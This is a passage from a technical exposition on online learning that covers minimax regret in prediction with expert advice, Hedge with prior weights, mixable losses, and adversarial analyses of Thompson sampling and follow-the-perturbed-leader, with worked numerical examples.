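Thomas Cover solved the two-expert game in 1965, and Gravin and colleagues give a simpler derivation. They also allow rounds in which both experts win or both lose, and show that such rounds do not help the adversary. Over 10,000 rounds the optimal regret is about 40, while the tuned Hedge bound is about 59. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that Hedge's worst-case regret is √(T ln N / 2), so the difference is not due to a loose proof. No algorithm can improve on that value when both T and N are large, but improvement is possible with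 few experts.

### Three experts and more

Gravin and colleagues prove that, for any number of experts, some least favourable prior is balanced, meaning that every expert has the same expected reward in each round whatever has happened so far. All learners have the same expected regret against a balanced prior, so the adversary's problem is to make the leading experts tie as often as possible.

Gravin and colleagues solve the three-expert game exactly when its length is random. The game stops in each round with probability δ, so it lasts about 1/δ rounds. Unless all three experts are tied, an optimal adversary tosses a fair coin and gives a reward either to the leader alone or to the other two together. If all three are tied, it picks one winner at random. The optimal regret is

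(2/3) · (1 − δ) / √(1 − (1 − δ)²)

which is close to (2/3)/√(2δ) when δ is small. For two experts the factor 2/3 becomes 1/2. With δ = 0.01, the optimal regret is about 4.7 for three experts and 3.5 for two.

The optimal learner again follows each expert with the probability that it will finish best if the optimal adversary chooses the remaining rewards. Let d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃ be the gaps between the totals of the first, second and third-placed experts, and let ξ = (1 − √(1 − (1 − δ)²)) / (1 − δ). The probabilities are:

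- Leader: 1 − ξ^(d₁₂)/2 − ξ^(d₁₃+d₂₃)/6
- Second: ξ^(d₁₂)/2 − ξ^(d₁₃+d₂₃)/6
- Last: ξ^(d₁₃+d₂₃)/3

When all three are tied, each probability is 1/3. With δ = 0.01 and totals of 20, 15 and 10, the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. This rule is Thompson sampling with the least favourable prior as its model of the adversary. Gravin and colleagues prove that no sequence of rewards can make its regret exceed the optimal value, which is a stronger guarantee than a Bayesian one.

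They also proposed COMB, a simple adversary for any number of experts. In each round, it ranks the experts by total reward and tosses a fair coin to decide whether those in odd or even places win. Gravin and colleagues conjectured that COMB is optimal in the limit of long games. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Gabillon prove in *Near Minimax Optimal Players for the Finite-Time 3-Expert Prediction Problem* that, for three experts and a fixed number of rounds, it is optimal up to a small additive term. Later work confirmed the conjecture for four experts.

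The conjecture is false for five experts. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that the optimal adversary splits the experts in first and third place from the other three. COMB, which puts the fifth-placed expert with the first and third, is optimal only when the top two experts are tied and the next two are also tied. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, October 2026) proves that with six or more experts, no fixed split by rank is optimal throughout the game. The best split must depend on the sizes of the gaps between experts as well as their order. This makes the least favourable prior much harder to describe, and nobody has yet identified it for six experts.

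The same paper lists the exact values for two to five experts. Converted to a long game with a known number of rounds, they compare with Hedge as follows:

| Experts | Optimal worst-case regret | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 √T | 0.589 √T |
| 3 | 0.532 √T | 0.741 √T |
| 4 | 0.627 √T | 0.833 √T |
| 5 | 0.692 √T | 0.897 √T |

For six or more experts, only bounds are known. The next table gives them for games of random length, as multiples of 1/√δ. The lower bounds and the earlier upper bounds come from Kobzar, Kohn and Wang.

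| Experts | Lower bound | Earlier upper bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.615 | 0.791 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.719 | 0.964 | 0.894 |
| 14 | 0.783 | 1.067 | 1.018 |

Calder and Drenska also show that the optimal value approaches √(π ln N / 8) in these units as the number of experts N grows.

### A regret bound without an algorithm

With few experts, the theorem helped researchers find optimal learners. They can also use it to prove that a good learner exists when nobody knows how to construct one. Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015) used it this way in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, for a game in which the learner picks a point between 0 and 1 each round. The adversary fixes a convex loss function for each round in advance, and the learner sees only the loss at its chosen point. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.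 Running Exp3 on a grid of points gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, but the best known lower bound was of order √T.

By the minimax theorem, it is enough to find a learner with low Bayesian regret for each prior over sequences of convex functions. Bubeck and colleagues do this with a modified form of Thompson sampling on a grid of about T points. In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

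1. Compute the posterior probability that each point will have the lowest total loss over the whole game.
2. Find the point with the lowest expected loss in the current round, and play it with probability at least 1/2.
3. Divide the remaining probability as Thompson sampling would, at half the usual weight, but leave out points that are very unlikely to be best overall and points that would not beat the current favourite this round even if they were. The favourite receives the probability left over.

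The proof shows that whenever the algorithm's expected regret in a round is large, its expected information gain about which point is best is also large. The total information it can gain is limited, which limits the total regret.

The argument depends on convexity. Without it, the prior could be over losses that are 0 at one random point, the same in every round, and 1 everywhere else. The learner would almost surely never find that point, and its regret would be T. Lowering a convex function at one point also changes it at many others, so observations elsewhere give information about the best point.

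The resulting bound on Bayesian regret has order √T log T for every prior, so some policy achieves the same order against every sequence of convex losses. This determines the growth rate up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants are so large that the bound in the proof is below the trivial bound of T only after about 45,000 rounds.

The proof does not construct a policy that works for every sequence. Finding one would require solving the full game between learner and adversary, which has an enormous number of plans. The modified Thompson sampling algorithm needs a prior as input, and its guarantee holds on average under that prior. Later researchers developed constructive methods that choose a suitable belief each round.

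Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that the 2015 proof of the minimax theorem leaves out some details, including the space on which the priors are defined. The result still seems to hold, because the learner plays on a finite grid and their own theorem covers any game with finitely many actions. They use the same approach for ordinary bandits to prove that some policy has regret of at most √(2NT), half the previous best bound, though this proof does not construct the policy either. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the new bound is about 447, compared with 679 for the Exp3 bound.

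Bubeck and colleagues left open whether unmodified Thompson sampling would be enough. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) reports that it can fail catastrophically on general convex losses in several dimensions, but proves that it has low regret when the loss varies in only one direction. Those results are for a loss function that stays the same in every round, so they do not settle the question for losses that change.

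### Equal values do not mean equal policies

A policy that is optimal under the least favourable prior can have very high worst-case regret. In the three-round example with fair coin flips, always following A has a Bayesian regret of 0.75, which equals the matching learner's and is the lowest any learner can achieve. But if B wins every round, always following A has a regret of 3. Over T rounds, its worst-case regret is T, while the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows only as √T.

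Solving the Bayesian problem for the least favourable prior may still give a poor policy for the worst case, and this problem is common. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that every prior has a deterministic best response, and in the experts game every deterministic learner has regret of at least T/2 on some sequence. The minimax policy is also a best response to the least favourable prior, but it has to randomise so that its regret on every sequence is no higher than its average regret under that prior. The prior alone does not determine how to randomise.

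### A given prior is not the worst prior

The theorem also takes the maximum over all priors on complete environments. These priors can make payoffs in different rounds depend on each other in any way, and the fair coin is the hardest of them in the two-expert game. A Bayesian regret bound for one particular prior therefore does not give a worst-case bound. A bound for every prior on a few parameters does not give one either if the model assumes that payoffs are independent given those parameters, because the theorem would then cover the worst parameter values but not an adversary who chooses the payoffs round by round.

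In the one-round example with a prior probability of 0.9, the minimax regret of 0.5 comes from a least favourable prior under which each action has probability 1/2 of being the one that can give a reward, and that action always gives it. A learner who is confident in the figure of 0.9 has no reason to consider this prior.

The theorem also extends to the mixed criteria, with their corresponding smaller sets of joint priors. In a finite game, the argument still works when such a set is closed and contains every mixture of its members. In the one-round example, the hardest joint prior for Bayesian sup regret switches on whichever action can give a reward, and the learner's best response has a regret of 0.1. For an uninformed adversary, the hardest choice is to switch on action 1 with probability 0.1, which gives every learner a regret of 0.09. Both values match the earlier calculations.

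Bounding Bayesian sup regret in this way requires a Bayesian bound that holds for every joint prior with the given distribution of λ, including priors under which the costs depend on the true parameter. The standard analysis of Thompson sampling does not cover all these priors, because it fixes a model of how payoffs arise from λ.

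## What does a prior do inside Hedge?

Hedge as described so far starts every action at weight 1. A learner with a prior can instead start each action a at its prior probability π(a), the probability that a will turn out to be the best action. The update rule stays the same, so after total rewards G(a) the weights are

π(a) · exp(η · G(a)) = exp(η · (G(a) + ln π(a) / η))

The prior therefore works as a head start in reward. If action 1 has prior probability 0.99 and action 2 has 0.01, Hedge gives them equal probability only when action 2's total reward exceeds action 1's by ln(99)/η. The head start shrinks as the learning rate η grows.

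### The bound with unequal starting weights

The upper half of the earlier proof carries over. The starting weights now sum to 1, so if G is the learner's expected total reward, the total weight after T rounds satisfies

ln W_{T+1} ≤ ηG + η²T/8

For the lower half, take any fixed distribution u over actions as the comparison, and let G(u) be the average of G(a) under u. Keeping only the actions to which u gives positive probability,

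W_{T+1} ≥ Σ_a u(a) · exp(η · G(a) − ln(u(a)/π(a)))

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials under u. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

ln W_{T+1} ≥ η · G(u) − KL(u, π), where KL(u, π) = Σ_a u(a) · ln(u(a)/π(a))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when u equals the prior and grows as u puts more probability on actions that the prior considers unlikely. Combining the two halves gives

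G(u) − G ≤ KL(u, π)/η + ηT/8

This holds for every payoff sequence. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, shows what the inequality leaves out. The regret against u is exactly

Σ_t δ_t + (KL(u, π) − KL(u, p_{T+1}))/η

where p_{T+1} is the final distribution over actions and δ_t is a cost between 0 and η/8 in each round. The bound replaces every δ_t by η/8 and drops the last divergence.

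If u puts all its probability on one action a, then KL(u, π) = ln(1/π(a)), and the regret against that action is at most ln(1/π(a))/η + ηT/8. An action with prior probability zero has an infinite bound because its weight stays at zero regardless of its rewards. Unequal prior weights also let Hedge handle infinitely many actions, which cannot all start with the same positive probability. With π(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), for example, ln(1/π(k)) is 0.69 for the first action and 13.8 for the thousandth.

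Spreading u over several actions is useful when many of them are good. If the prior is uniform over N actions and u is uniform over k of them, the divergence of u from the prior is ln(N/k). Nikolaou and Terzi (2026) use this fact in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 186 against the single best action and about 107 against the average of the best 100, if the learner tunes η for each comparison.

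The effects of the prior and the learning rate partly overlap. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) studies actions that are points in space, with linear losses and a Gaussian prior. In this setting, the average point under exponential weights moves exactly as in gradient descent, and the divergence becomes the squared distance from the starting point divided by twice the prior variance. Doubling the prior variance has the same effect on the predictions as doubling the learning rate η.

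### Averaging over the best action

Now suppose the best action really is drawn from π. The average of ln(1/π(a)) under π is the prior's entropy, H = Σ_a π(a) · ln(1/π(a)), so the average regret is at most H/η + ηT/8. The best learning rate is η = √(8H/T), which gives

average regret ≤ √(TH/2)

A uniform prior has H = ln N, so the formula gives the uniform Hedge bound. Any other prior has lower entropy and therefore a lower bound. The gain is small unless the prior is lopsided. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, a prior of 2/3 and 1/3 lowers the bound only from 58.9 to 56.4.

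The derivation assumes nothing about the payoffs except which action is best. So if λ denotes the best action, √(TH/2) bounds the Bayesian sup regret without a model of how payoffs arise from λ.

### Two actions and 10,000 rounds

Uniform Hedge has a bound of about 59 whichever of two actions is best. A prior of 0.99 and 0.01 has entropy 0.056, so the tuned learning rate is about 0.0067 and the average bound is 16.7. This average combines two very different figures:

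- If the favoured action is best, the bound is 0.01005/0.0067 + 8.4, or about 10.
- If the other action is best, the bound is 4.605/0.0067 + 8.4, or about 696.

Keeping the same prior and raising the learning rate moves regret from the second case to the first.

| Learning rate | Head start in points | Bound if favoured action is best | Bound if other action is best | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
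| 0.0028 | 1,621 | 7.1 | 1,628 | 23.3 |
| 0.0067 | 687 | 9.9 | 696 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 13.5 | 473 | 18.1 |
| 0.02 | 230 | 25.5 | 255 | 27.8 |
| 0.04 | 115 | 50.3 | 165 | 51.4 |
| 0.061 | 76 | 76.0 | 152 | 76.8 |

Lowering the learning rate below 0.0028 (first row) or raising it above 0.061 (last row) makes both bounds worse. Above about 0.047, both are already worse than uniform Hedge's bound of 59, so a learner who wants to react that quickly should drop the prior.

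Hedge's regret can come close to the figure of 696. Suppose the unfavoured action earns 1 in every round and the favoured one earns 0. Hedge with η = 0.0067 takes about 687 rounds to give the two actions equal probability, and its total regret is about 688.5. In Balsubramani's identity, the prior accounts for 688 of this and the per-round terms for 0.5.

Much of this loss comes from using one learning rate for both actions. The favoured action's bound is lowest at a learning rate of 0.0028, and the other's at 0.061. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, Koolen studies which pairs of regret guarantees any algorithm can achieve with two actions. In long games, an algorithm can guarantee regret of at most √(T · ln(1/π(a))) against both actions at once, for every prior, and no smaller constant factor works for every prior. For the prior of 0.99 and 0.01, this bound is about 10 for the favoured action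 and 215 for the other.

Koolen's exact formula gives an even better pair, with a regret of 10 against the favoured action and about 100 against the other. The optimal learner plays like the matching learner in the two-expert game, but gives the favoured action a head start. Here the head start is about 90 points, compared with 687 for Hedge, and the learner begins by playing the favoured action with probability 0.82 instead of 0.99. Entering a strong belief directly as a starting weight therefore adds more regret against the other action than is needed to protect the favoured one.

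Other algorithms avoid tuning without solving for the optimal trade-off. AdaNormalHedge, from *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015), has no learning rate to set. Its regret bound is still smaller when the prior is close to the comparison distribution, and the learner does not need to know that distribution in advance.

A learner needs full information to favour one action without incurring large regret against another. By Koolen's formula, a learner that sees both payoffs can hold its regret against the favoured action to 1 and its regret against the other to about 195. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that under bandit feedback, a worst-case regret of B against one action forces a regret of at least order TN/B against some other. Constant regret against the favoured action therefore means regret proportional to T against another action, because a learner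 that rarely tries the other actions cannot find out that one of them is better.

### When Hedge is exactly Bayes' rule

The weights above look like a posterior, since each is a prior probability times a factor that depends on the data. They are a posterior when the losses are logarithmic and η = 1. Suppose each action a is a forecaster that gives probability f_a(y) to each possible outcome y. Its logarithmic loss is −ln f_a(y), so Hedge multiplies its weight by exp(ln f_a(y)) = f_a(y), which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

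Two forecasters start with equal prior weights. Every day, the first gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4. It rains on the first day and stays dry on the second. The first forecaster's weight goes from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 2/5, the same numbers as in the earlier example of a posterior. The learner announces the weighted average of the forecasts, which is 0.6 on the first day and 0.667 on the second. Its total loss is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.333 = 1.61. The second forecaster has the lower loss of the two, −ln 0.4 − ln 0.6 = 1.43, so the learner's regret is 0.18.

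The learner's total loss is always −ln Σ_a π(a) · L(a), where L(a) is the probability that forecaster a gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The sum is at least π(a) · L(a) for each forecaster a, so regret against a is at most ln(1/π(a)). This bound has no term that grows with T. Foster and Rakhlin prove it for a uniform prior and emphasise that it holds for any sequence of outcomes. Bayesian prediction under logarithmic loss therefore has a worst-case guarantee even when no forecaster describes how the outcomes arise.

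### Mixable losses

Some other losses also avoid the growing term. A loss is η-mixable if, for any forecasts and any weights w, a single prediction exists whose loss is at most

−(1/η) · ln Σ_a w(a) · exp(−η · loss(a))

whatever the outcome. The right-hand side is called the mix loss. Over T rounds the mix losses add up to at most the loss of forecaster a plus ln(1/π(a))/η, so a learner that makes such a prediction every round has regret of at most ln(1/π(a))/η, however long the game lasts. Logarithmic loss is 1-mixable, and the weighted average forecast meets the condition with equality. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, describe this constant as the price of the distance between the initial guess and the best expert. They also cite Vovk's converse, which says that regret can stay constant only if the loss is mixable.

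Squared error on outcomes of 0 or 1 is mixable with η = 2. If two equally weighted forecasters predict 0 and 1, the mix loss is 0.283 whichever is right. Predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25 in both cases, which is below the mix loss, as mixability requires.

General bounded payoffs fail the same test. Suppose two actions have equal weight, and one will lose 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. However it divides its probability between them, its expected loss is at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. The mix loss is below 1/2 for every η > 0, by about η/8 when η is small. This shortfall is the per-round term δ_t, which *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) calls the mixability gap. The learner cannot blend two actions as it can blend two forecasts, so it must choose a small η to keep the gap small.

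Koolen finds that in certain games with logarithmic loss, every optimal trade-off between experts comes from Bayesian mixing with some prior. With bounded payoffs, however, choosing a prior is not enough to reach the best trade-off, as the pair of 10 and 100 illustrates.

### Why Hedge trusts the data less

Using η = 1 with bounded payoffs treats each point of reward as one unit of log-likelihood, which can make regret much larger than necessary. If two actions take turns earning 1, uniform Hedge with η = 1 plays the one about to earn 1 with probability 0.5 when they are tied and 0.27 when the other is one point ahead. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,155, compared with about 29 at the tuned rate of 0.0235.

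Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, describe the learning rate η as a temperature on the likelihood. Raising every likelihood to the power η, with η below 1, slows the posterior's updates. They note that this choice can matter a great deal when the model is wrong.

At its tuned rate, Hedge updates as cautiously as a Bayesian who believes the better of two actions wins only slightly more than half the rounds. Suppose exactly one of the two actions earns 1 each round, and the Bayesian believes that the better action wins each round independently with probability θ. Each win then multiplies that action's odds of being the better one by θ/(1 − θ). Hedge multiplies the odds of playing that action by exp(η), so the two updates match when η = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). A rate of 1 corresponds to θ = 0.73, and the tuned rate of 0.0235 corresponds to θ = 0.506.

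Over 10,000 rounds, an action that wins with probability 0.506 leads by about 118 points on average, while chance alone produces differences of around 100. So Hedge updates like a Bayesian who expects the better action to be barely distinguishable from the other. A Bayesian with good reason to believe that θ = 0.73 would learn much faster but do badly if the wins alternated.

### A prior over actions and a prior over environments

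The prior in Hedge covers only which action will be best, whereas the prior in Thompson sampling comes with a model of the payoffs. Many payoff models lead to the same prior over the best action.

Suppose action 1 is the better one with probability 0.99. In one model, the better action earns 1 every round and the other earns 0. In another, the better action wins only 50.6% of rounds. A Bayesian who knows that the first model is true learns which action is better after playing action 1 once, so the average regret is 0.01. Under the second model, the same learner would need thousands of rounds to be reasonably sure. Hedge with the same prior and a learning rate of 0.0067 responds to the same payoff totals in the same way under both models, and its average regret in the first is about 8.4. Apart from the prior, Hedge can use knowledge about the payoffs only through its learning rate, which is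 a single number.

*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2013) places the Bayesian and Hedge updates in one framework. Its experts are models that predict the average reward of each action, and Thompson sampling is the version that updates their weights using the logarithmic loss of those predictions. A model gains weight by predicting well, even when it correctly predicts that the chosen action will earn little. Hedge instead gives weight to actions that earn reward. The paper's analysis assumes that one of the models predicts average rewards correctly.

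A learner with a full model can still give Hedge part of it by using each action's probability of being best as its starting weight. In the earlier example with success rates, the beliefs Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 1) give action A a probability of 2/3 of having the higher rate. Hedge can start from weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and keep its guarantee for every payoff sequence, but it does not use the assumption that success rates stay fixed or the beliefs about how far apart the two rates are likely to be.

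## How does Thompson sampling fare against an adversary when every payoff is seen?

Thompson sampling normally relies on a model of the payoffs, but an adversary who chooses them round by round may not fit that model. In *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, Terenin and Negrea (2025) therefore put the prior on the adversary's future payoffs. They start from the three-expert game that Gravin and colleagues solved, where the optimal learner already works this way, and extend the method to other priors, any number of experts and a fixed number of rounds.

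### Simulating the rest of the game

Each round has three steps:

1. Add up the real payoffs of every action so far.
2. Draw payoffs for the current round and all later ones from the prior, given the payoffs already seen.
3. Add the simulated payoffs to the real ones and play the action with the highest total.

The learner therefore plays each action with the probability its prior assigns to that action being best in hindsight. The usual version of Thompson sampling instead uses the probability that the action has the highest mean.

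Suppose there are two experts and four rounds, exactly one expert earns 1 in each round, and the learner's prior treats each round as a fair coin flip. Expert 1 wins round one. The learner then simulates the remaining three rounds, which have eight equally likely outcomes. Expert 1 finishes ahead in the four outcomes where it wins at least two more rounds, and the experts tie in the three where it wins exactly one more. If the learner splits ties evenly, it plays expert 1 with probability 4/8 + 3/16 = 11/16, or about 0.69. Hedge, tuned for four rounds, has a learning rate of about 1.18 and plays expert 1 with probability 0.76.

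Hedge's probability of picking the leader depends only on the size of the lead, while the simulating learner's also depends on the number of rounds left. With a one-point lead, the simulating learner picks the leader with probability 11/16 when three rounds remain and 3/4 when one remains, because there are fewer simulated rounds in which the lead could be overturned.

Under the fair-coin prior, past rounds carry no information about future ones, so the learner learns nothing about the adversary. Someone who believed this prior would expect both experts to earn 1/2 per round on average, and so would have no reason to prefer either. The simulated future is useful as a way to randomise the learner's choices.

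### Prior regret and excess regret

Terenin and Negrea split regret into the amount that the learner would expect if its prior were true and a correction for the real adversary. Let γ_t(a) be the simulated payoff of action a in round t, and let G_t be the list of real totals after t rounds. Define

Φ_t(f) = E max_a [ f(a) + γ_t(a) + … + γ_T(a) ]

This is the expected final total of the best action if the current totals are f and the learner simulates rounds t to T. Before play, it is Φ_1(0). After the last round there is nothing left to simulate, so Φ_{T+1}(G_T) is the real total of the best action. The change from the first value to the last is the sum of the changes in each round. If g_t is the learner's expected reward in round t, then

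regret = Φ_1(0) + Σ_t [ Φ_{t+1}(G_t) − Φ_t(G_{t−1}) − g_t ]

Now let m_t be the reward that the learner would expect in round t if the payoffs came from the prior. Subtracting the sum of the m_t from the first term and adding it to the second gives two parts:

- Prior regret: Φ_1(0) − Σ_t m_t
- Excess regret: Σ_t [ Φ_{t+1}(G_t) − Φ_t(G_{t−1}) − g_t + m_t ]

In the four-round game, Φ_1(0) is 2.75 and each m_t is 1/2, so the prior regret is 0.75. If expert 1 wins every round, the excess builds up as follows.

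| Round | Expected best total before the round | After the round | Learner's expected reward | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.8750 | 0.1250 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 1.0000 | 0 |

The total excess is 0.1875 and the regret is 0.9375. The same figures hold for all ten sequences that do not end in a tie. For the six sequences that end in a tie, the excess is −0.3125 and the regret is 0.4375. Excess regret can therefore be negative, and in this game it averages zero over the 16 sequences.

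The learner's worst-case regret is 0.94, compared with 1.00 for the tuned Hedge and an optimum of 0.75. The gap between 0.94 and 0.75 comes entirely from how the learner breaks ties. The matching learner described earlier runs the same simulation but breaks a final tie in favor of the expert that led one round before, and its excess is zero on every sequence.

### Equalising priors

Terenin and Negrea use the term "equalising" for the balanced priors of Gravin and colleagues, against which all learners have the same expected regret. If such a prior also uses only payoffs that the adversary is allowed to choose, its prior regret is a lower bound on every learner's worst-case regret. Terenin and Negrea therefore look for an equalising prior whose prior regret matches the minimax regret up to a constant factor, and run Thompson sampling with it. If the excess is never of a larger order than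 the prior regret, Thompson sampling achieves the optimal growth rate.

### Bounding the excess

It remains to bound the excess for every payoff sequence, which Terenin and Negrea do with Bregman divergences. For a convex function, the Bregman divergence from one point to another is the function's value at the new point minus a straight-line prediction from the old one.

The slope of Φ_t at the current totals has a simple meaning. A tiny increase in one action's total raises the maximum only when that action wins the simulation, so the slope in that action's direction is the probability p_t(a) that the learner plays it. The straight-line prediction for round t is therefore an increase equal to the learner's expected reward g_t, and the divergence is

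D_t = Φ_t(G_t) − Φ_t(G_{t−1}) − g_t

The excess in round t is the same expression as D_t, except that Φ_{t+1}(G_t) + m_t replaces Φ_t(G_t). The function Φ_t includes one more simulated round than Φ_{t+1}. If the prior is equalising and its rounds are independent, that extra round adds m_t plus mean-zero noise to every action's total payoff. By Jensen's inequality, such noise inside a maximum cannot lower the maximum's average. So Φ_t(G_t) is at least Φ_{t+1}(G_t) + m_t, and the excess in each round is at most D_t. Terenin and Negrea reach the same bound by a longer route through convex duality.

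The divergence is large when a single round's payoffs would shift the learner's probabilities a lot. With two experts, it is easy to calculate. Let the simulated difference between the experts be Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation s in each round, and let real payoffs lie between 0 and 1. When the learner simulates n rounds, a one-point change in the lead moves its probabilities by at most 1/(s√(2πn)), and D_t is at most half of that. The sum of 1/√n for n from 1 to T is at most 2√T, which gives

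- Prior regret = s · √(T/(2π))
- Excess regret ≤ (1/s) · √(T/(2π))

The learner overreacts to each round if s is small and gives too little weight to the past if s is large. At s = 1 the two terms add up to about 0.80√T, or 80 over 10,000 rounds, compared with an optimal regret of about 40. The bound is loose because it uses a divergence, which is never negative, to bound an excess that is often negative.

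For N experts, Terenin and Negrea simulate independent Gaussian payoffs with standard deviation σ, and let real payoffs range from −1 to 1. The largest of N standard Gaussian variables averages at most √(2 ln N), so the prior regret is at most σ√(2T ln N). The divergence with n simulated rounds is at most √(2 ln N)/(σ√n), and these terms sum to at most (2/σ)√(2T ln N). Setting σ = √2 gives

regret ≤ 4√(T ln N)

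This has the same order as the Hedge bound, because the noise over a whole game has a standard deviation proportional to √T, and taking the maximum over N experts multiplies this by a factor of order √(ln N). Independent fair-coin payoffs give a lower bound of the same order. This prior does not directly give one, because Gaussian payoffs can fall outside the allowed range.

The bound has a larger constant than Hedge's. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, the bound halves to 303 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, compared with 107 for Hedge. Much of this difference may come from a loose proof. For two experts, the general formula gives 167, while the direct calculation above gives 80 for the same algorithm.

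### A continuum of actions

Hedge already solves the finite problem, so the new analysis is more useful when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose that in each round the learner picks a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, and the adversary picks a payoff function with values between −β and β and slope at most λ (a Lipschitz function). The learner then sees the whole function.

Hedge could run on a grid of points, but the grid becomes impractical in several dimensions. With d = 3, β = 1 and λ = 10, keeping the rounding loss below 0.01 per round requires about 650 million points. Terenin and Negrea simulate whole functions instead, using a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. In their prior, each simulated function has mean zero, and its values at x and x′ have covariance

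β² · exp(−λ|x − x′|/β)

They arrive at this form by imagining an adversary who plays zigzag functions with random spikes, then taking a Gaussian approximation. (The paper prints the variance as β and the length scale as 1/λ, which agree with this formula only when β = 1.) In the revised version of the paper, which extends the original result from an interval to a cube, the regret is of order

β · √(T · d · log(1 + √d · λ/β))

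The rate depends on the maximum slope only through a logarithm. It also lacks the extra √(log T) factor that Terenin and Negrea say earlier methods of this type have because they use a grid.

The proof depends on how quickly the prior's correlation falls with distance. A Lipschitz function can change at most in proportion to the distance between two points, and for this kernel one minus the correlation also shrinks in proportion to distance. For the smoother squared-exponential kernel, it shrinks with the square of the distance, so the condition in the proof fails. The guarantee therefore does not cover the smoother prior, though its regret may still be low.

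The learner must maximize a complicated random function every round, and Terenin and Negrea assume that it can. The constant in their bound is about 83, so with d = 1, β = 1 and λ = 10 the bound falls below the trivial 2T only after about 4,100 rounds. They expect the rate to be optimal but leave out a rigorous proof of the lower bound.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithms add random noise to each action's total payoff and play the action with the highest result. Terenin and Negrea's learner is one of these algorithms and uses the simulated future as its noise. In round t, the noise has a standard deviation proportional to √(T − t + 1), so it shrinks as the game goes on.

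Earlier analyses of the family excluded this form of Thompson sampling because they did not allow shrinking noise. Terenin and Negrea's argument covers both shrinking noise and noise of constant size. With constant noise the bound is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 215 instead of 303 in the example with 10 actions. Their Bayesian interpretation helps in choosing the noise, especially for a continuum of actions, but it does not give the best constant in the bound.

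Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior on each action's mean also belongs to the family. Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2020), in *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, credit Aditya Gopalan with this observation in 2013 and report that he used it to derive a worst-case regret bound. Suppose the learner has a flat prior on the means and models payoffs as having variance s². After n rounds, its posterior for an action with total payoff G has mean G/n and variance s²/n. Multiplying a draw from this posterior by n gives G plus noise of variance s²n. Under full information n is the same for every action, so the multiplication does not change which action has the highest draw.

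The beta version for two experts fits the same description. Suppose exactly one expert wins each round, expert 1 has won o rounds and lost z, and the learner starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), on expert 1's success rate. The probability that a draw from Beta(o + 1, z + 1) exceeds 1/2 equals the probability of at most o heads in o + z + 1 fair coin tosses, by a standard identity that Lewi and colleagues use in their proofs. Since o + z + 1 = t in round t, the learner acts as if it added t imaginary fair-coin rounds to the real score. Terenin and Negrea's method with a fair-coin prior adds T − t + 1 such rounds.

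One form of Thompson sampling therefore reacts to a lead near the start of the game, and the other near the end. The table shows the probability that each form plays an expert that leads by 10 points in a game of 10,000 rounds.

| Learner | After 100 rounds | After 9,900 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) prior on the success rate | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Fair-coin prior on the future | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Hedge, learning rate 0.0235 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

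After 100 rounds, a 10-point lead is fairly good evidence that the leading expert has a higher success rate, but it is little help in predicting who will be ahead after 9,900 more fair coin tosses. Near the end of the game, the same lead is weak evidence about success rates, but the leader will probably finish ahead.

### Predicting an adversary's bits

The beta version assumes that the success rate is fixed, and an adversary can violate this assumption. Lewi and colleagues work out exactly how much harm this can do when the learner predicts a sequence of bits. The learner predicts 0 or 1 and then sees the bit, which also reveals the loss from the other prediction.

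A trade-off parameter q sets the loss for each kind of error. Predicting 1 when the bit is 0 gives a loss of q, and predicting 0 when the bit is 1 gives a loss of 1 − q, so the two losses are equal when q = 1/2. If ones appeared at random with probability θ, the expected loss would be q(1 − θ) for predicting 1 and (1 − q)θ for predicting 0, so predicting 1 would be better when θ is above q. The learner therefore draws θ from its beta posterior each round and predicts 1 if the draw exceeds q.

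To find the worst sequences, Lewi and colleagues study what happens when two neighbouring bits change places. The swap keeps the numbers of ones and zeros the same, so it does not change the benchmark or any later prediction, and only the two swapped rounds matter. For example, if q = 1/2 and the learner has seen a single 1, its expected number of errors in those rounds is 0.25 + 0.875 = 1.125 when the next bits are 1 and then 0, and 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 when they are 0 and then 1. When ones are ahead, putting the zero earlier raises the regret, and when zeros are ahead, putting the one earlier raises it. When the counts are level, the order makes no difference.

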